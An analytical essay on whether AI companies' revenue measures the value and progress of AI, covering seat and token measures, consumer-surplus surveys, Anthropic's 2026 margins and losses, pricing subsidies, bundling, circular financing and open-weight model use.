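Transformative AI would presumably do whole jobs, which would affect the usage measures in different ways, sometimes in opposite directions. Suppose a firm buys each of its 1,000 office workers a $125-a-month seat, for $1.5 million a year, and later replaces 100 of them with agents that each use $20,000 worth of tokens a year. Its seats fall by 10%, while its total AI spending more than doubles, to $3.35 million a year. The number of customers spending more than $100,000 a year doesn't change.

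| Measure | If AI assists with tasks | If AI replaces whole jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Rise with users and with longer tasks | Rise much faster than users |
| Paid seats | Rise until most staff have one | Level off, then fall with headcount |
| Customers above $100,000 | Rise as firms adopt AI | Change little, as most large firms already qualify |
| Signed commitments | Stay small relative to revenue | Probably grow, as firms without the staff need a guaranteed supply |
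| Spending as a share of customers' costs | Stays small | Climbs towards a visible fraction of payroll |

Token volumes would rise quickly in both cases, so their growth does little to distinguish between the two. If seat numbers fell while metered spending rose at the same firms, that would be much stronger evidence of replacement, provided the firms hadn't switched to a different billing plan.

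Metered billing ties spending to the credits that agents consume, which don't measure value, since an agent that fails after 100 steps uses more of them than one that succeeds after ten. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, nevertheless described metered billing for agents as "spending tied directly to the value these agents deliver", according to Millward's report.

*The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) cites an OpenAI study in which agent use grew fastest among people who are not software developers, including those in legal, sales, recruiting and marketing roles, though they started from a low base. These users all still have jobs, so counting them can show AI spreading to new occupations but not how many jobs it has eliminated.

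The most direct measure is the share of customers' costs that goes to AI, and so far it is tiny. Half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, pay Anthropic $100,000 or more a year, and Fried reports that those firms spent less than 0.1% of their total expenses on Anthropic in the third quarter. For a company that spends $20 billion a year, that is under $20 million, less than the cost of 200 employees at $100,000 each. If Claude replaced many more workers than that, it did so for a small fraction of their wages.

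## Revenue as a lower bound on the value of AI

The largest American firms spend less than 0.1% of their costs on Claude, but a product can be worth far more to its buyers than they pay for it. You and Bye treat revenue as "a real-world handle on the usefulness of today's AI", and the usual argument for doing so runs as follows:

1. Buyers pay no more for a product than they expect it to be worth to them.
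2. Total payments are therefore no more than the total value that buyers expect.
3. So AI developers' revenue is a floor under the economic value of AI.

Inferring economic value from the value buyers expect also requires assuming that buyers are right on average and that their gains don't come at other people's expense.

Consumer surplus is what a product is worth to its buyers beyond what they pay. By definition:

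buyers' value = payments + consumer surplus

In this invented example, three people use the same AI assistant for a month:

| User | Most they would pay | What they pay | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer | $400 | $100 | $300 |
| Teacher | $50 | $20 | $30 |
| Student on the free version | $15 | $0 | $15 |
| Total | $465 | $120 | $345 |

The developer's revenue is about a quarter of what the assistant is worth to its users. If the developer doubled the programmer's price, the programmer would still buy, and revenue would rise to $220 even though the assistant had not improved.

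Revenue is a lower bound on AI's value to buyers before the cost of supply is subtracted. If serving these three people cost $500, they would still get $465 of value, but the service would cost more than the value it produced. Revenue therefore remains a lower bound when developers sell below cost, but it is weaker evidence about whether AI is worth its cost.

### Payments that exceed the value

Buyers sometimes overspend by mistake. One company reportedly spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month after forgetting to set usage limits, and presumably never expected that much benefit. Large firms are especially prone to this because the employee who runs up the bill doesn't pay it.

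Spending on experiments is harder to classify. Suppose a firm spends $100,000 on a trial that it thinks has a one-in-ten chance of saving $2 million. The expected saving is $200,000, so the trial is a sensible purchase even though it will probably save nothing. If many firms run similar trials and the odds really are one in ten, their combined savings will exceed what they paid. But if the true chance is one in fifty, the average saving is only $40,000, and payments overstate the value by a factor of 2.5. Enthusiasm for a new technology tends to bias firms' estimates in the same direction, so their errors may not cancel out.

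Some buyers pay with money their supplier invested in them. If a developer invests $10 million in a start-up that then spends it on the developer's models, the developer's revenue rises by $10 million. That payment is still evidence of how much the start-up values the models if it could have spent the money elsewhere, but very weak evidence if the deal required it to buy the developer's products.

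Repeat purchases weaken all three worries. Suppose 30% of new customers are mistaken about a product's value, and each month half of those still mistaken find out and leave. After six months, fewer than 1% of the remaining customers are mistaken. Anthropic's customers have also increased their spending roughly ninefold in a year, which few would do after a disappointing start. However, ninefold growth means that eight ninths of their current spending is less than a year old. Their record shows that their early spending was worthwhile, but their most recent spending is largely untested. Firms also struggle to measure what AI saves them, so a mistaken customer may take much longer than a few months to find out.

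A buyer can gain from AI at someone else's expense. If two law firms on opposite sides of a case each spend $50,000 on AI to outdo the other, both may think the money was well spent even if the outcome stays the same. Fraud is worse because the victims lose what the buyer gains. In *How to analyze 1,503,894 words in 22 minutes*, Van Ess (2026) used Anthropic's estimate of 5% to 7% to calculate that customers who broke its rules brought in at least $814 million in the first half of 2026. The same percentages of nine months' revenue come to $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Nobody outside the company knows how much of that paid for anything harmful.

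This objection matters less for timelines than for social welfare. The law firms would not pay for a model that couldn't help them win, so their spending is still evidence of what the model can do.

### Competition and the innovator's share

Revenue may also be far below the true value of AI. Suppose a model can use $2 of computing to review a contract that would take $500 of a lawyer's time. A developer with no rivals could charge a few hundred dollars, but two developers with equally good models would undercut each other until the price was close to $2. Revenue per contract would then be about 99% lower for the same service.

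According to Anthropic's prospectus, as reported in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026), completing a task with Claude Opus 5.5 costs customers 40% less than with Opus 5. A customer who gives the newer model the same work gets at least as much value but contributes 40% less to revenue.

The economist William Nordhaus estimated that American companies captured about 2.2% of the gain from the new technologies they introduced after the Second World War, according to *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), a digest from the National Bureau of Economic Research. Their share was about 7% in the first year. It then shrank by about 20% a year, to roughly 1% by the tenth, as patents expired, rivals copied the idea or worked around it, and better products appeared.

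The share of the gain that innovators keep varies by industry. Drug companies can keep a good deal of it because they have strong patents and well-defined products. Nobody owns improvements in weather forecasting, so nearly all of the gain goes to customers. Nordhaus expected software and other information businesses to keep less than average, because information costs a lot to produce and little to reproduce. AI models are also expensive to develop and cheap to copy.

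Nordhaus estimated that innovators capture about 2.2% of the value of their innovations, but he was measuring profits above the normal return on investment. Revenue also has to pay for chips, electricity and staff, so a developer that breaks even has captured none of the gain in his sense, however large its sales. It would therefore be a mistake to divide the $131 billion a year that OpenAI and Anthropic were earning at the end of October 2026 by 2.2% and conclude that AI is worth about $6 trillion a year.

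### What users would want in exchange for giving up AI

In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) tried to measure consumer surplus directly. They surveyed American adults who used AI, about 1,500 in July 2025 and about 1,900 in March 2026. They asked each person whether they would give up all AI tools for a month, starting the next morning, for a sum drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500.

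Because different people received different offers, the answers trace out a demand curve. The researchers fitted this formula to them:

Pr(accept *p* dollars) = Λ(α + β ln *p*)

Λ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability, and α and β are parameters estimated from the data. The median valuation, exp(−α/β), is the offer that half of users would accept. The mean is the area from $0 to $500 under the curve showing the share of users who refuse each offer. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* explains that the answers already measure surplus after the price, because anyone who gives up a paid plan for a month also saves the fee. The annual total is the mean multiplied by the number of users and by 12.

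| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean valuation per month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| Median valuation per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| American users aged 18–64 | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Consumer surplus per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

The lab's third survey, in July 2026, put the total at $183 billion. OpenAI's consumer business earned about $5 billion worldwide in the third quarter, an annual rate of $20 billion. Collis and Brynjolfsson had earlier estimated the American surplus at $97 billion for 2024, against about $7 billion in revenue. Their estimate appeared in a Wall Street Journal article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025). By those figures, payments were 7% of the total value. The 2024 estimate is somewhat doubtful because the team's own small survey that December found a median valuation of 52 cents a month.

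The large gap between mean and median is the main weakness of the method. About 12% of people refused even $500. Counting them at $500 each contributes $60 to the mean of $124.50, or nearly half. Some may have meant it, in which case the cap understates their valuation. Others may have distrusted the offer or answered carelessly, as people can when no money changes hands. The blogger stevenc81 argued in *what ai is actually worth* that a few enthusiasts inflate the average and that work use belongs in business accounts, and put the surplus at about $25 billion, with a range from $5 billion to $60 billion.

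The sum of everyone's valuations depends on the mean, not the median. A fairer test of the doubt is to assume that everyone who refused $500 places no value on AI. The surplus in March then falls to about $89 billion, which is still more than four times OpenAI's annualised consumer revenue.

These surveys are better evidence of how much value revenue misses than of how fast AI is improving. They ask about all AI tools at once, so the answers include the value of things models could already do years ago. Between March and July 2026, the average valuation fell slightly and the whole increase in total value came from user growth, even though OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue rose 75% in the second quarter. Ordinary users seem to have noticed little of the improvement that businesses were paying for, or else the newest users needed AI less than earlier users did.

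Firms also receive a surplus, and consumer surveys miss most of it. Coyle and Poquiz, discussed in the review *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets*, argue that national accounts may also understate this surplus when AI saves time or improves quality in ways that market prices don't reflect.

### Developers' use of their own models

Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). No customer pays for that work, so it adds to revenue only through the products it improves.

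Adding the value of AI developers' use of their own models would barely raise the lower bound. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) cites OpenAI data on the tenth of its researchers who use AI most. Their use of coding agents rose from about $1,000 each per day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. If 1,000 researchers each used $7,000 worth on 250 days a year, the total would be $1.75 billion, or 3.5% of OpenAI's revenue run rate. This use matters for timelines because it speeds up the development of better models.

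The best outside evidence on how much AI speeds up AI development comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. METR spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying research at Anthropic, using internal performance data, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the explanation and tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. If so, Anthropic would have improved its models at roughly 1.2 times its earlier pace without AI.

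The estimate is fragile. It ranges from 1.1× to 2.9× depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4× when other developers' models are included. Anthropic, which could redact non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of what remains concerns tasks with clear answers, which may not resemble the harder parts of research.

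Revenue and AI progress can also move in opposite directions when developers use more of their computing power internally. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, discussed how AI developers were shifting computing power from serving customers to their own research. When capacity is scarce, this shift reduces current sales but may bring better models sooner, so a forecaster who watched only revenue would mistake a possible speedup for a slowdown. A developer presumably expects the research to be worth at least as much as the sales it gives up, so those sales are a rough substitute for a price, but outsiders can't see the figure.

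Anthropic appears to regard this use as central to its business. Mowshowitz reads the company's prospectus as a plan for "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves AI, and notes Anthropic's claim that it will otherwise lose to rivals. A company about to sell shares has reason to promote that prospect. Arvind Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, takes the possibility seriously but argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. If he is right, internal use could speed the arrival of AGI more than that of transformative AI.

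### The comparison with knowledge workers' wages

Dwarkesh Patel had earlier argued that low revenue pointed to longer timelines. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) reasoned that knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so firms would spend trillions on tokens if models could do the same work. He said revenue was "4 orders of magnitude off" because the models were nowhere near as capable as people. He dismissed slow diffusion as an excuse, since firms hire people all the time and a model with human abilities would be easier to take on than a person. It could read a company's files in minutes, and a firm could copy one that had already proved itself.

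The gap was smaller than Patel wrote. OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined run rate of about $30 billion at the time, three orders of magnitude below $30 trillion. By the end of October 2026, the gap had narrowed to a factor of about 230.

Even very capable AI could earn developers little revenue if its prices were low. If AI did all $30 trillion of knowledge work and competition pushed its price down to 1% of the wages it replaced, developers would earn $300 billion a year, a little over twice OpenAI's and Anthropic's October run rate. Prices probably wouldn't fall that far at first, because firms would bid against each other for limited computing power. That supports Patel's case, but the wage comparison doesn't account for chip supply.

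Better evidence for Patel's view is that employers still pay these wages, since a firm that could get the same work for a hundredth of the cost would have a strong reason to stop. According to Rijo, employers pay an average of under $75 a month for each user of Anthropic's enterprise product who doesn't write code, which is less than 1% of the cost of a $100,000 employee. They pay for both the product and the employee, as they would with a tool. Slow adoption could explain part of this, and Patel and those who expect diffusion to take years disagree about how much.

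By November 2026 Patel expected superintelligence, AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field, by 2030. Patel cited AI's recent results in mathematics and developers' internal use of AI as reasons for the change, which had little to do with revenue. Patel also argued that AI research, like mathematics, has many problems whose solutions a computer can check. Patel (2026), *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, still called current models "worse than humans at almost everything". A model could be poor at most jobs, and earn little from them, but be good enough at AI research to speed up the development of its successors. It is still uncertain whether enough of AI research is checkable for this to happen, and METR's evidence comes mostly from checkable tasks.

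Revenue can rule out low estimates of AI's value but not high ones. Subtracting 7% from the October run rate for customers who broke the rules, and a further fifth as a guess at mistaken and experimental purchases, leaves about $97 billion a year. Anyone who thinks AI is worth less than that to its buyers has to explain why they keep paying, but a value ten times as high would be consistent with every revenue figure.

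## Prices below cost, free access and bundling

Even if customers keep paying for AI, the revenue may be weak evidence of how much they value it, because investors may be covering part of the bill. Someone who gets $5 worth of computing for $1 may buy a lot of it and stop when the price rises. Four pricing practices raise this doubt, and they bias revenue in different directions.

| Practice | Effect on revenue as evidence of demand |
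|---|---|
| Selling below the cost of serving | Overstates what customers would spend at a sustainable price, if they are sensitive to price |
| Flat monthly fees | Understate heavy subscribers' use and overstate light subscribers' use |
| Free access | Understates use and value, until advertising turns the same use into revenue |
| Bundling AI with other products | Adds revenue that nobody chose to spend on AI, or hides AI revenue inside other products |

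### What AI developers spend money on

Serving costs are what a developer pays, mostly for computing power, to answer customers' requests. They rise with use, while the cost of training a model, including the experiments and salaries behind it, does not. Developers also commit to computing capacity long before they know how much they will sell. Anthropic typically signs contracts 12 to 18 months ahead, according to *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026). The paper compares the company to an airline that leases aircraft and starts paying when they arrive, whether or not it fills the seats.

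A developer can therefore lose money overall while making money on every sale. Suppose it charges $1 for an answer that costs 15 cents to serve, sells 10 billion answers a year, and spends $10 billion on training and research. It loses $1.5 billion, and selling more answers would shrink the loss. It would subsidise its customers' use only if it charged less than 15 cents an answer, and each extra answer would then add to the loss.

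### The 85% margin

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers. Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, in The Information, highlighted a margin of 85% from Anthropic's prospectus. Kahn's figures give the same margin, with revenue of $16.28 billion and $2.4 billion spent on serving tokens to customers in the first half of 2026. The margin leaves out training, research, sales staff and administration, and the period it covers ends in June, before Anthropic's computing costs jumped.

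Anthropic's total computing and infrastructure expense for those six months was $8.945 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Serving customers accounted for at most 27% of it. The rest went on training, research, Anthropic's own use of its models, and any idle capacity.

Anthropic decides how to divide its computing costs between serving and research, and outsiders can't check the split. *Anthropic's S-1* (Smalera, 2026) reported that the writer Ed Zitron had argued before the filing that Anthropic's projected operating profit reflected favourable accounting for computing. But even if Anthropic had counted all its computing, including training, as a serving cost, it would still have kept 45% of its first-half revenue.

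About $13.1 billion of Anthropic's first-half revenue came from metered fees, which leaves about $3.2 billion from subscriptions. Serving all customers cost $2.4 billion by Anthropic's accounting, so subscriptions as a whole covered their serving costs even if all of that cost came from subscribers.

Serving costs rose 135% between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, so they must have been about $1 billion in the earlier period. Revenue was then $1.16 billion, which left a gross margin of only about 12%. Anthropic may well have sold some products below cost, and the sceptics' objection was much stronger then. But below-cost pricing doesn't explain the growth since, because revenue rose fourteenfold while the cost of serving customers little more than doubled.

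Outside estimates of the margin before the filing were much lower than 85%. Patience relayed a figure of roughly 50%, and the investment-research firm PitchBook (2026) put the second quarter at about 44%. Those estimates may have counted some research computing as a cost of serving customers, which would explain why they are close to the 45% above. Cloud providers also take commissions estimated at 6–10% of Anthropic's revenue. If Anthropic does not count these as serving costs, subtracting them would lower the margin to 75–79%.

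### Profits and losses

The next table gives Anthropic's 2026 results in billions of dollars. Computing costs for each of the first two quarters are calculated from the first-half total and their 64% growth in the second quarter.

| Quarter | Revenue | Computing and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of computing | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2026 | 4.7 | 3.4 (est.) | $1.40 | −1.7 |
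| Q2 2026 | 11.6 | 5.6 (est.) | $2.08 | +0.97 |
| Q3 2026 | 17.0 | 9.9 | $1.72 | −0.57 |

According to Tully, Anthropic earned about 69 cents for every dollar it spent on computing in the last quarter of 2025. That spending includes training, so the ratio is not a gross margin.

In its amended prospectus, quoted in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), Anthropic attributes its third-quarter loss mainly to two items. It spent $5 billion on computing under short-term commitments, which costs much more than capacity under its multi-year contracts, and it took a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. Without the donation charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The short-term computing matters more for whether Anthropic subsidizes its customers. If all of it went on serving them, on top of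 serving costs at the earlier 15% of revenue, the gross margin would have been about 55%. Even on that pessimistic assumption, the average sale comfortably covered its serving cost.

Strauss and O'Reilly explain that $94.3 billion of Anthropic's $104 billion net loss over nine months arose because shares it had promised to investors rose in value. Most of the loss is therefore unrelated to the price of tokens.

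Anthropic's operating profits will also become harder to compare over time. Until recently it mostly bought computing as a service and booked the cost as capacity became available. It has now signed $161 billion of five-year equipment leases with the chip company Broadcom, and the accounting for those leases spreads the cost over a longer period.

OpenAI's finances look much worse than Anthropic's, though outsiders know far less about them. According to Smalera, The Information reported a first-quarter operating margin of about minus 122% on revenue of roughly $5.7 billion. That means OpenAI spent about $2.22 for every dollar it took in and lost about $7 billion. The figure is unaudited, and OpenAI may define it differently from Anthropic. It also covers all operating costs, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI makes or loses money on each paid request. The objection about subsidies is therefore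 still open for OpenAI, while for Anthropic it now applies only to particular customers.

### One subscription worked through

Anthropic's most expensive individual plan costs $200 a month. The table compares that fee with the cost of the same use at Claude Opus 5.5's API list prices, which Sacra reports as $4 per million tokens read and $20 per million written. The table assumes that serving costs are 15% of the list price, in line with the 85% margin, and ignores discounts for reused text.

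| Subscriber | Tokens read per month | Tokens written per month | Price through the API | Estimated serving cost | Left over from the $200 fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 10 million | 1 million | $60 | $9 | $191 |
| Heavy | 100 million | 10 million | $600 | $90 | $110 |
| Very heavy | 250 million | 25 million | $1,500 | $225 | −$25 |

The heavy subscriber pays a third of the list price, and Anthropic still makes money. People who call such plans heavily subsidised are usually comparing the fee with the API price, not with the cost of serving the subscriber. The fee falls below serving cost only when use exceeds about $1,333 a month at list prices, if the plan's limits allow that much. The threshold is probably higher, since the 85% margin is an average over discounted and full-price sales.

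The bottom row is plausible. The top 5% of Anthropic's enterprise users spend an average of $1,500 a month ($18,000 a year), according to *SemiAnalysis解读Anthropic招股书*, 许's account of a discussion at SemiAnalysis. Enterprise customers usually pay a fee per seat plus API rates. The same work can therefore bring Anthropic $200 a month from an individual and $1,500 a month from a company.

In June 2026, Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* described AI use as "still partially subsidized" and noted that new usage limits had frustrated customers. A subsidy is plausible for the heaviest subscribers, whom limits affect most, but Anthropic's average sale can't be subsidized if the filing is right. Strauss and O'Reilly point out that Anthropic doesn't publish its token volumes or its revenue and cost per token, so nobody outside the company can tell which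 products lose money.

### Free users and advertising

Roughly nine in ten ChatGPT users pay nothing, but serving them still costs OpenAI money. Participants in the SemiAnalysis discussion said this cost lowers the company's margin.

A rough calculation suggests that ordinary chat by free users adds only modestly to OpenAI's losses. A user's 100 short questions a month would cost about 60 cents at Sonnet 5.5's API prices. If serving costs are 15% of that, or 9 cents, 920 million free users would cost about $250 million a quarter, less than 4% of OpenAI's reported first-quarter loss. The true cost could be higher, because free users also make images and upload long files, and OpenAI's costs may be higher than Anthropic's. But even ten times this estimate would explain only about a third of the loss, and most of the rest would have to come from things like training, research and staff.

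Advertising can turn free use into revenue even if the models don't change. OpenAI has tested ads in ChatGPT's free version and in Go, its cheap paid plan. If ads earned $1 a month from each of the 920 million free users, OpenAI would add $11 billion a year, more than a fifth of its run rate. Advertisers pay to reach an audience, so ad revenue would be good evidence of how many people use ChatGPT but poor evidence of how much work it can do. A forecaster would want to subtract it before comparing OpenAI's growth with earlier years.

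Meta, which owns Facebook, makes its money from advertising. PitchBook (2026) argues that because Meta doesn't need to profit from selling AI, it prices its Muse Spark model near or below cost to turn AI into a cheap commodity. These low prices probably limit what OpenAI and Anthropic can charge.

### Bundling

When a company sells AI as part of another product, there is no separate payment to show what the AI was worth. Google, for example, can build Gemini into Search, its office software, Android and Chrome. Any benefit to Google may then appear as advertising revenue or office subscription renewals, and nobody can separate it from the rest.

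Bundling can also make revenue overstate demand for AI. Suppose a software company adds an AI assistant to an office suite and raises the price by $3 a month for each employee. A customer with 1,000 employees pays $36,000 a year more, and the seller could report all of that as AI revenue even if only 50 employees ever open the assistant. The customer may have paid because changing its office software would have cost more.

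Cloud contracts can have the same effect. A firm that has promised to spend $10 million with a cloud provider, and is $1 million short as the year ends, may buy $1 million of AI because it owes the money either way. This could matter for Anthropic, which made 48% of its first-half revenue through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to *Anthropic’s IPO* (Lorica, 2026). How much of that revenue went toward existing commitments is unknown. Such spending can't make up most of the revenue for long, because a customer whose usage grows every month will soon use up any shortfall and start spending new money.

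Bundling distorts metered sales least, because they bring in revenue only when customers use the product. About four fifths of Anthropic's revenue comes from metered use, so its figures are less exposed to bundling than Google's and Microsoft's.

### Circular financing

Cloud and chip companies invest in AI developers, which then spend much of the money with the investors. InterCapital reports that in April 2026 Amazon committed a further $25 billion to Anthropic, with $5 billion up front and the rest dependent on commercial milestones. Under the same agreement, Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years.

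If Anthropic spends the first $5 billion of Amazon's investment on Amazon's computing, Amazon's cloud revenue rises by $5 billion. Anthropic's revenue doesn't change, because an investment is not a sale. So circular financing mostly inflates the suppliers' revenue. It also makes their profits look higher. Smalera cites a Fortune report that roughly half of Amazon's and Google's recent AI profit gains came from writing up the value of their Anthropic stakes.

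Investment adds directly to a developer's revenue only if it comes back as purchases of the developer's models, for example when an investor or a start-up that the developer has funded buys them. It could also raise revenue indirectly, by letting a developer sell below cost for years. There is little sign of that at Anthropic. Mowshowitz notes that the company has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. Its computing and infrastructure bill between the start of 2025 and September 2026 was about $26 billion, so customers must have paid for most of it.

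Borrowed money may become more important. A separate company has bought Google's chips to lease to Anthropic, using about $35 billion of debt, of which Broadcom guarantees $29 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. If lenders lost confidence, deals like this would stop and developers would have less computing power for training. That might slow progress even if all past revenue were sound.

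### Sales limited by computing capacity

Revenue understates demand when a developer can't serve everyone who wants to buy. With a lead time of 12 to 18 months, the long-term capacity that Anthropic received in the third quarter of 2026 would have been ordered between January and September 2025, when its run rate was between $1 billion and about $5 billion. By the end of September 2026, the run rate was about $71 billion. This growth helps explain why Anthropic had to pay a premium for extra computing at short notice and why it limited customers' usage. Jeremie Eliahou Ontiveros of SemiAnalysis expects additional capacity to speed up revenue growth.

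A shortage of computing capacity doesn't convincingly explain the whole slowdown, though. Anthropic's computing costs rose 77% in the third quarter while its revenue rose only 47%, although the premium on short-term capacity accounts for some of the difference. Anthropic also cut prices during the quarter. A company that can't meet demand would normally keep or raise its prices, unless competitors forced it to cut them or a new model was much cheaper to run. The sources who described OpenAI's flat run rate in the autumn blamed a disappointing model, not a shortage of chips.

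### Revenue at prices that cover all costs

To cover all costs, including training and research, at the same sales volume, Anthropic would have needed to raise prices by about 3.3% in the third quarter, and OpenAI by about 122% in the first. If demand instead responds to price with elasticity *e*, multiplying prices by *m* multiplies revenue by *m* to the power (1 − *e*).

| Price elasticity | Revenue left at Anthropic after a 3.3% increase | Revenue left at OpenAI after a 122% increase |
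|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 102% | 149% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 98% | 67% |
| 2 | 97% | 45% |

With an elasticity of 2, the two companies' combined October run rate of $131 billion would fall to about $101 billion, a loss equal to roughly two months of growth at the pace of early 2026. This is a severe test because it assumes that OpenAI's finances haven't improved since the first quarter. Subsidies on this scale could lead someone to overestimate demand, but they can't account for a fourfold rise in revenue in a year.

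The table also shows why OpenAI probably couldn't fix its losses with higher prices alone. If elasticity is above 1, a price increase reduces revenue while the cost of research stays the same. OpenAI would have to sell more or spend less on research, and cutting research would be risky. Lorica notes that models released in the previous six months brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, so a developer that stopped training would soon have little to sell. Training is in practice a running cost of keeping customers, and a developer can't keep prices too low to cover it for long.

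Good measurements of the elasticity of demand don't seem to exist. The clearest recent price change, Anthropic's cuts in the third quarter, came partly with new model versions, so nobody can separate the effect of the lower prices from that of the better models. The industry's elasticity is what matters for timelines, and it is lower than a single developer's because a customer who finds Claude too expensive can move to a rival.

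Some customers do respond to price. In June, Axios described companies' "sticker shock" over AI bills and quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling concern over costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far". According to the SemiAnalysis discussion, many firms don't let staff use the most advanced models and restrict some roles to Sonnet, whose list price is half that of Opus.

Other evidence suggests that buyers care more about results. After counting the human time lost to failures, PitchBook calculated that a typical office task cost about $2.56 with Claude Opus 4.8, one of the most expensive models, and $5.83 with the cheapest model. On those numbers, the price of Opus tokens could more than double before the cheapest model became the better buy. This is an analyst's estimate that depends heavily on the value of an hour of someone's time. It shows why a firm might tolerate higher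 prices but doesn't show that firms would. Large companies could afford them, since doubling the price of Claude would add less than 0.1% to the expenses of the Fortune 500 firms that buy it. However, the managers who approve AI budgets may notice only that the bill has doubled.

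## Open-weight and self-hosted models that earn their developers little or nothing

A customer who finds Claude too expensive can also switch to an open-weight model, which may earn its developer little or nothing. Suppose a firm needs 1 trillion tokens a year. At invented but plausible prices, its choice of supplier makes a large difference to the revenue record:

| How the firm gets its tokens | What it spends | Who receives the money | Added to AI developers' revenue |
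|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model through its developer's API | $2 million | The developer | $2 million |
| Open-weight model through its developer's API | $400,000 | The developer | $400,000 |
| Open-weight model through a hosting company | $300,000 | The host | Nothing, or a licence fee |
| Open-weight model on the firm's own machines | $250,000 | Chip and electricity suppliers, staff | Nothing |

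A hosting company runs open-weight models on its own or rented chips and sells access by the token. Its rivals can offer the same models, so competition pushes the price towards the cost of chips and electricity. Whether the developer gets a share depends on the licence. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen under permissive licences, which require no payment. The licences for Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Meta's Muse Spark Open require hosts with more than $20 million in revenue to make a separate agreement. Courts have tested few of these terms.

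When people run AI models on their own devices, no one may be selling them AI. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes East African farmers who use a model offline on their phones to diagnose disease in cassava leaves. This use does not appear in any revenue figure or token count.

### Traffic through gateways

The best data come from gateways, services that pass requests from customers' software to many developers' models and count the tokens. One gateway, OpenRouter, serves developers and individuals who like to switch between models. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) covers 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic. Some of the researchers work for a16z, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenRouter. Nagle and Yue estimate, according to MIT Sloan, that OpenRouter accounts for about 1% of world spending on running models, and Nagle expects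 its users to be unusually willing to try open models.

Vercel's gateway carries traffic from finished applications, mostly on the web. Databricks, which sells data software and hosts open-weight models, covers more than 10,000 organisations, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA en entreprise* (2026). Of the three, Databricks is the closest to ordinary corporate use.

The table's 2025 figures come from MIT Sloan and from Aubakirova and colleagues. The Vercel figures come from Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026), Vaughan-Nichols's *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (2026), and heise online (2026). The Databricks figures come from Blake's *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (2026).

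| Gateway | Period | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter | May–September 2025 | about 20% | about 4% |
| OpenRouter | Late 2025 | about 33% | – |
| Vercel | June 2026 | 29% | just under 4% |
| Vercel | August 2026 | 56% | 14% |
| Vercel | Reported in October 2026 | over 70% | – |
| Databricks | July 2026 | 7.3% | – |
| Databricks | November 2026 | 30.9% | – |

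The percentages are rising everywhere, but their levels depend heavily on who uses the gateway. Vercel handles tens of trillions of tokens a month, which Google's API processes in a day or two, so a few customers with large, repetitive jobs could change its percentages substantially. The Databricks rise is more impressive because it started from a low base among ordinary companies, although the data cover only four months.

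Vercel's customers don't seem to have moved much existing work from closed to open-weight models. Vercel reported that spending rose 37% in July while the average price per token fell 13.6%, so tokens must have risen about 59%. If August's traffic only matched July's, closed models handled about as many tokens in August as in June, and nearly all the additional work went to open-weight models.

### Chinese developers, hosts and surveys

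Chinese companies train most of the popular open-weight models but publish no revenue series comparable to OpenAI's or Anthropic's. Their models' traffic on other companies' gateways is a poor substitute for revenue data. On OpenRouter, DeepSeek's models handled 14.4 trillion tokens in the year to November 2025, Qwen 5.6 trillion and Moonshot's 0.9 trillion. At 39 cents per million tokens, the price of one popular DeepSeek model there, the year's DeepSeek traffic would have cost customers under $6 million, which DeepSeek would have shared with other hosts.

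Mozilla counted seven Chinese open-weight models among the ten most used on OpenRouter in August 2026, and weekly requests to DeepSeek had grown 12.6-fold in a year. These counts miss most use inside China. Only 5% of the tokens that Aubakirova and colleagues examined were in simplified Chinese.

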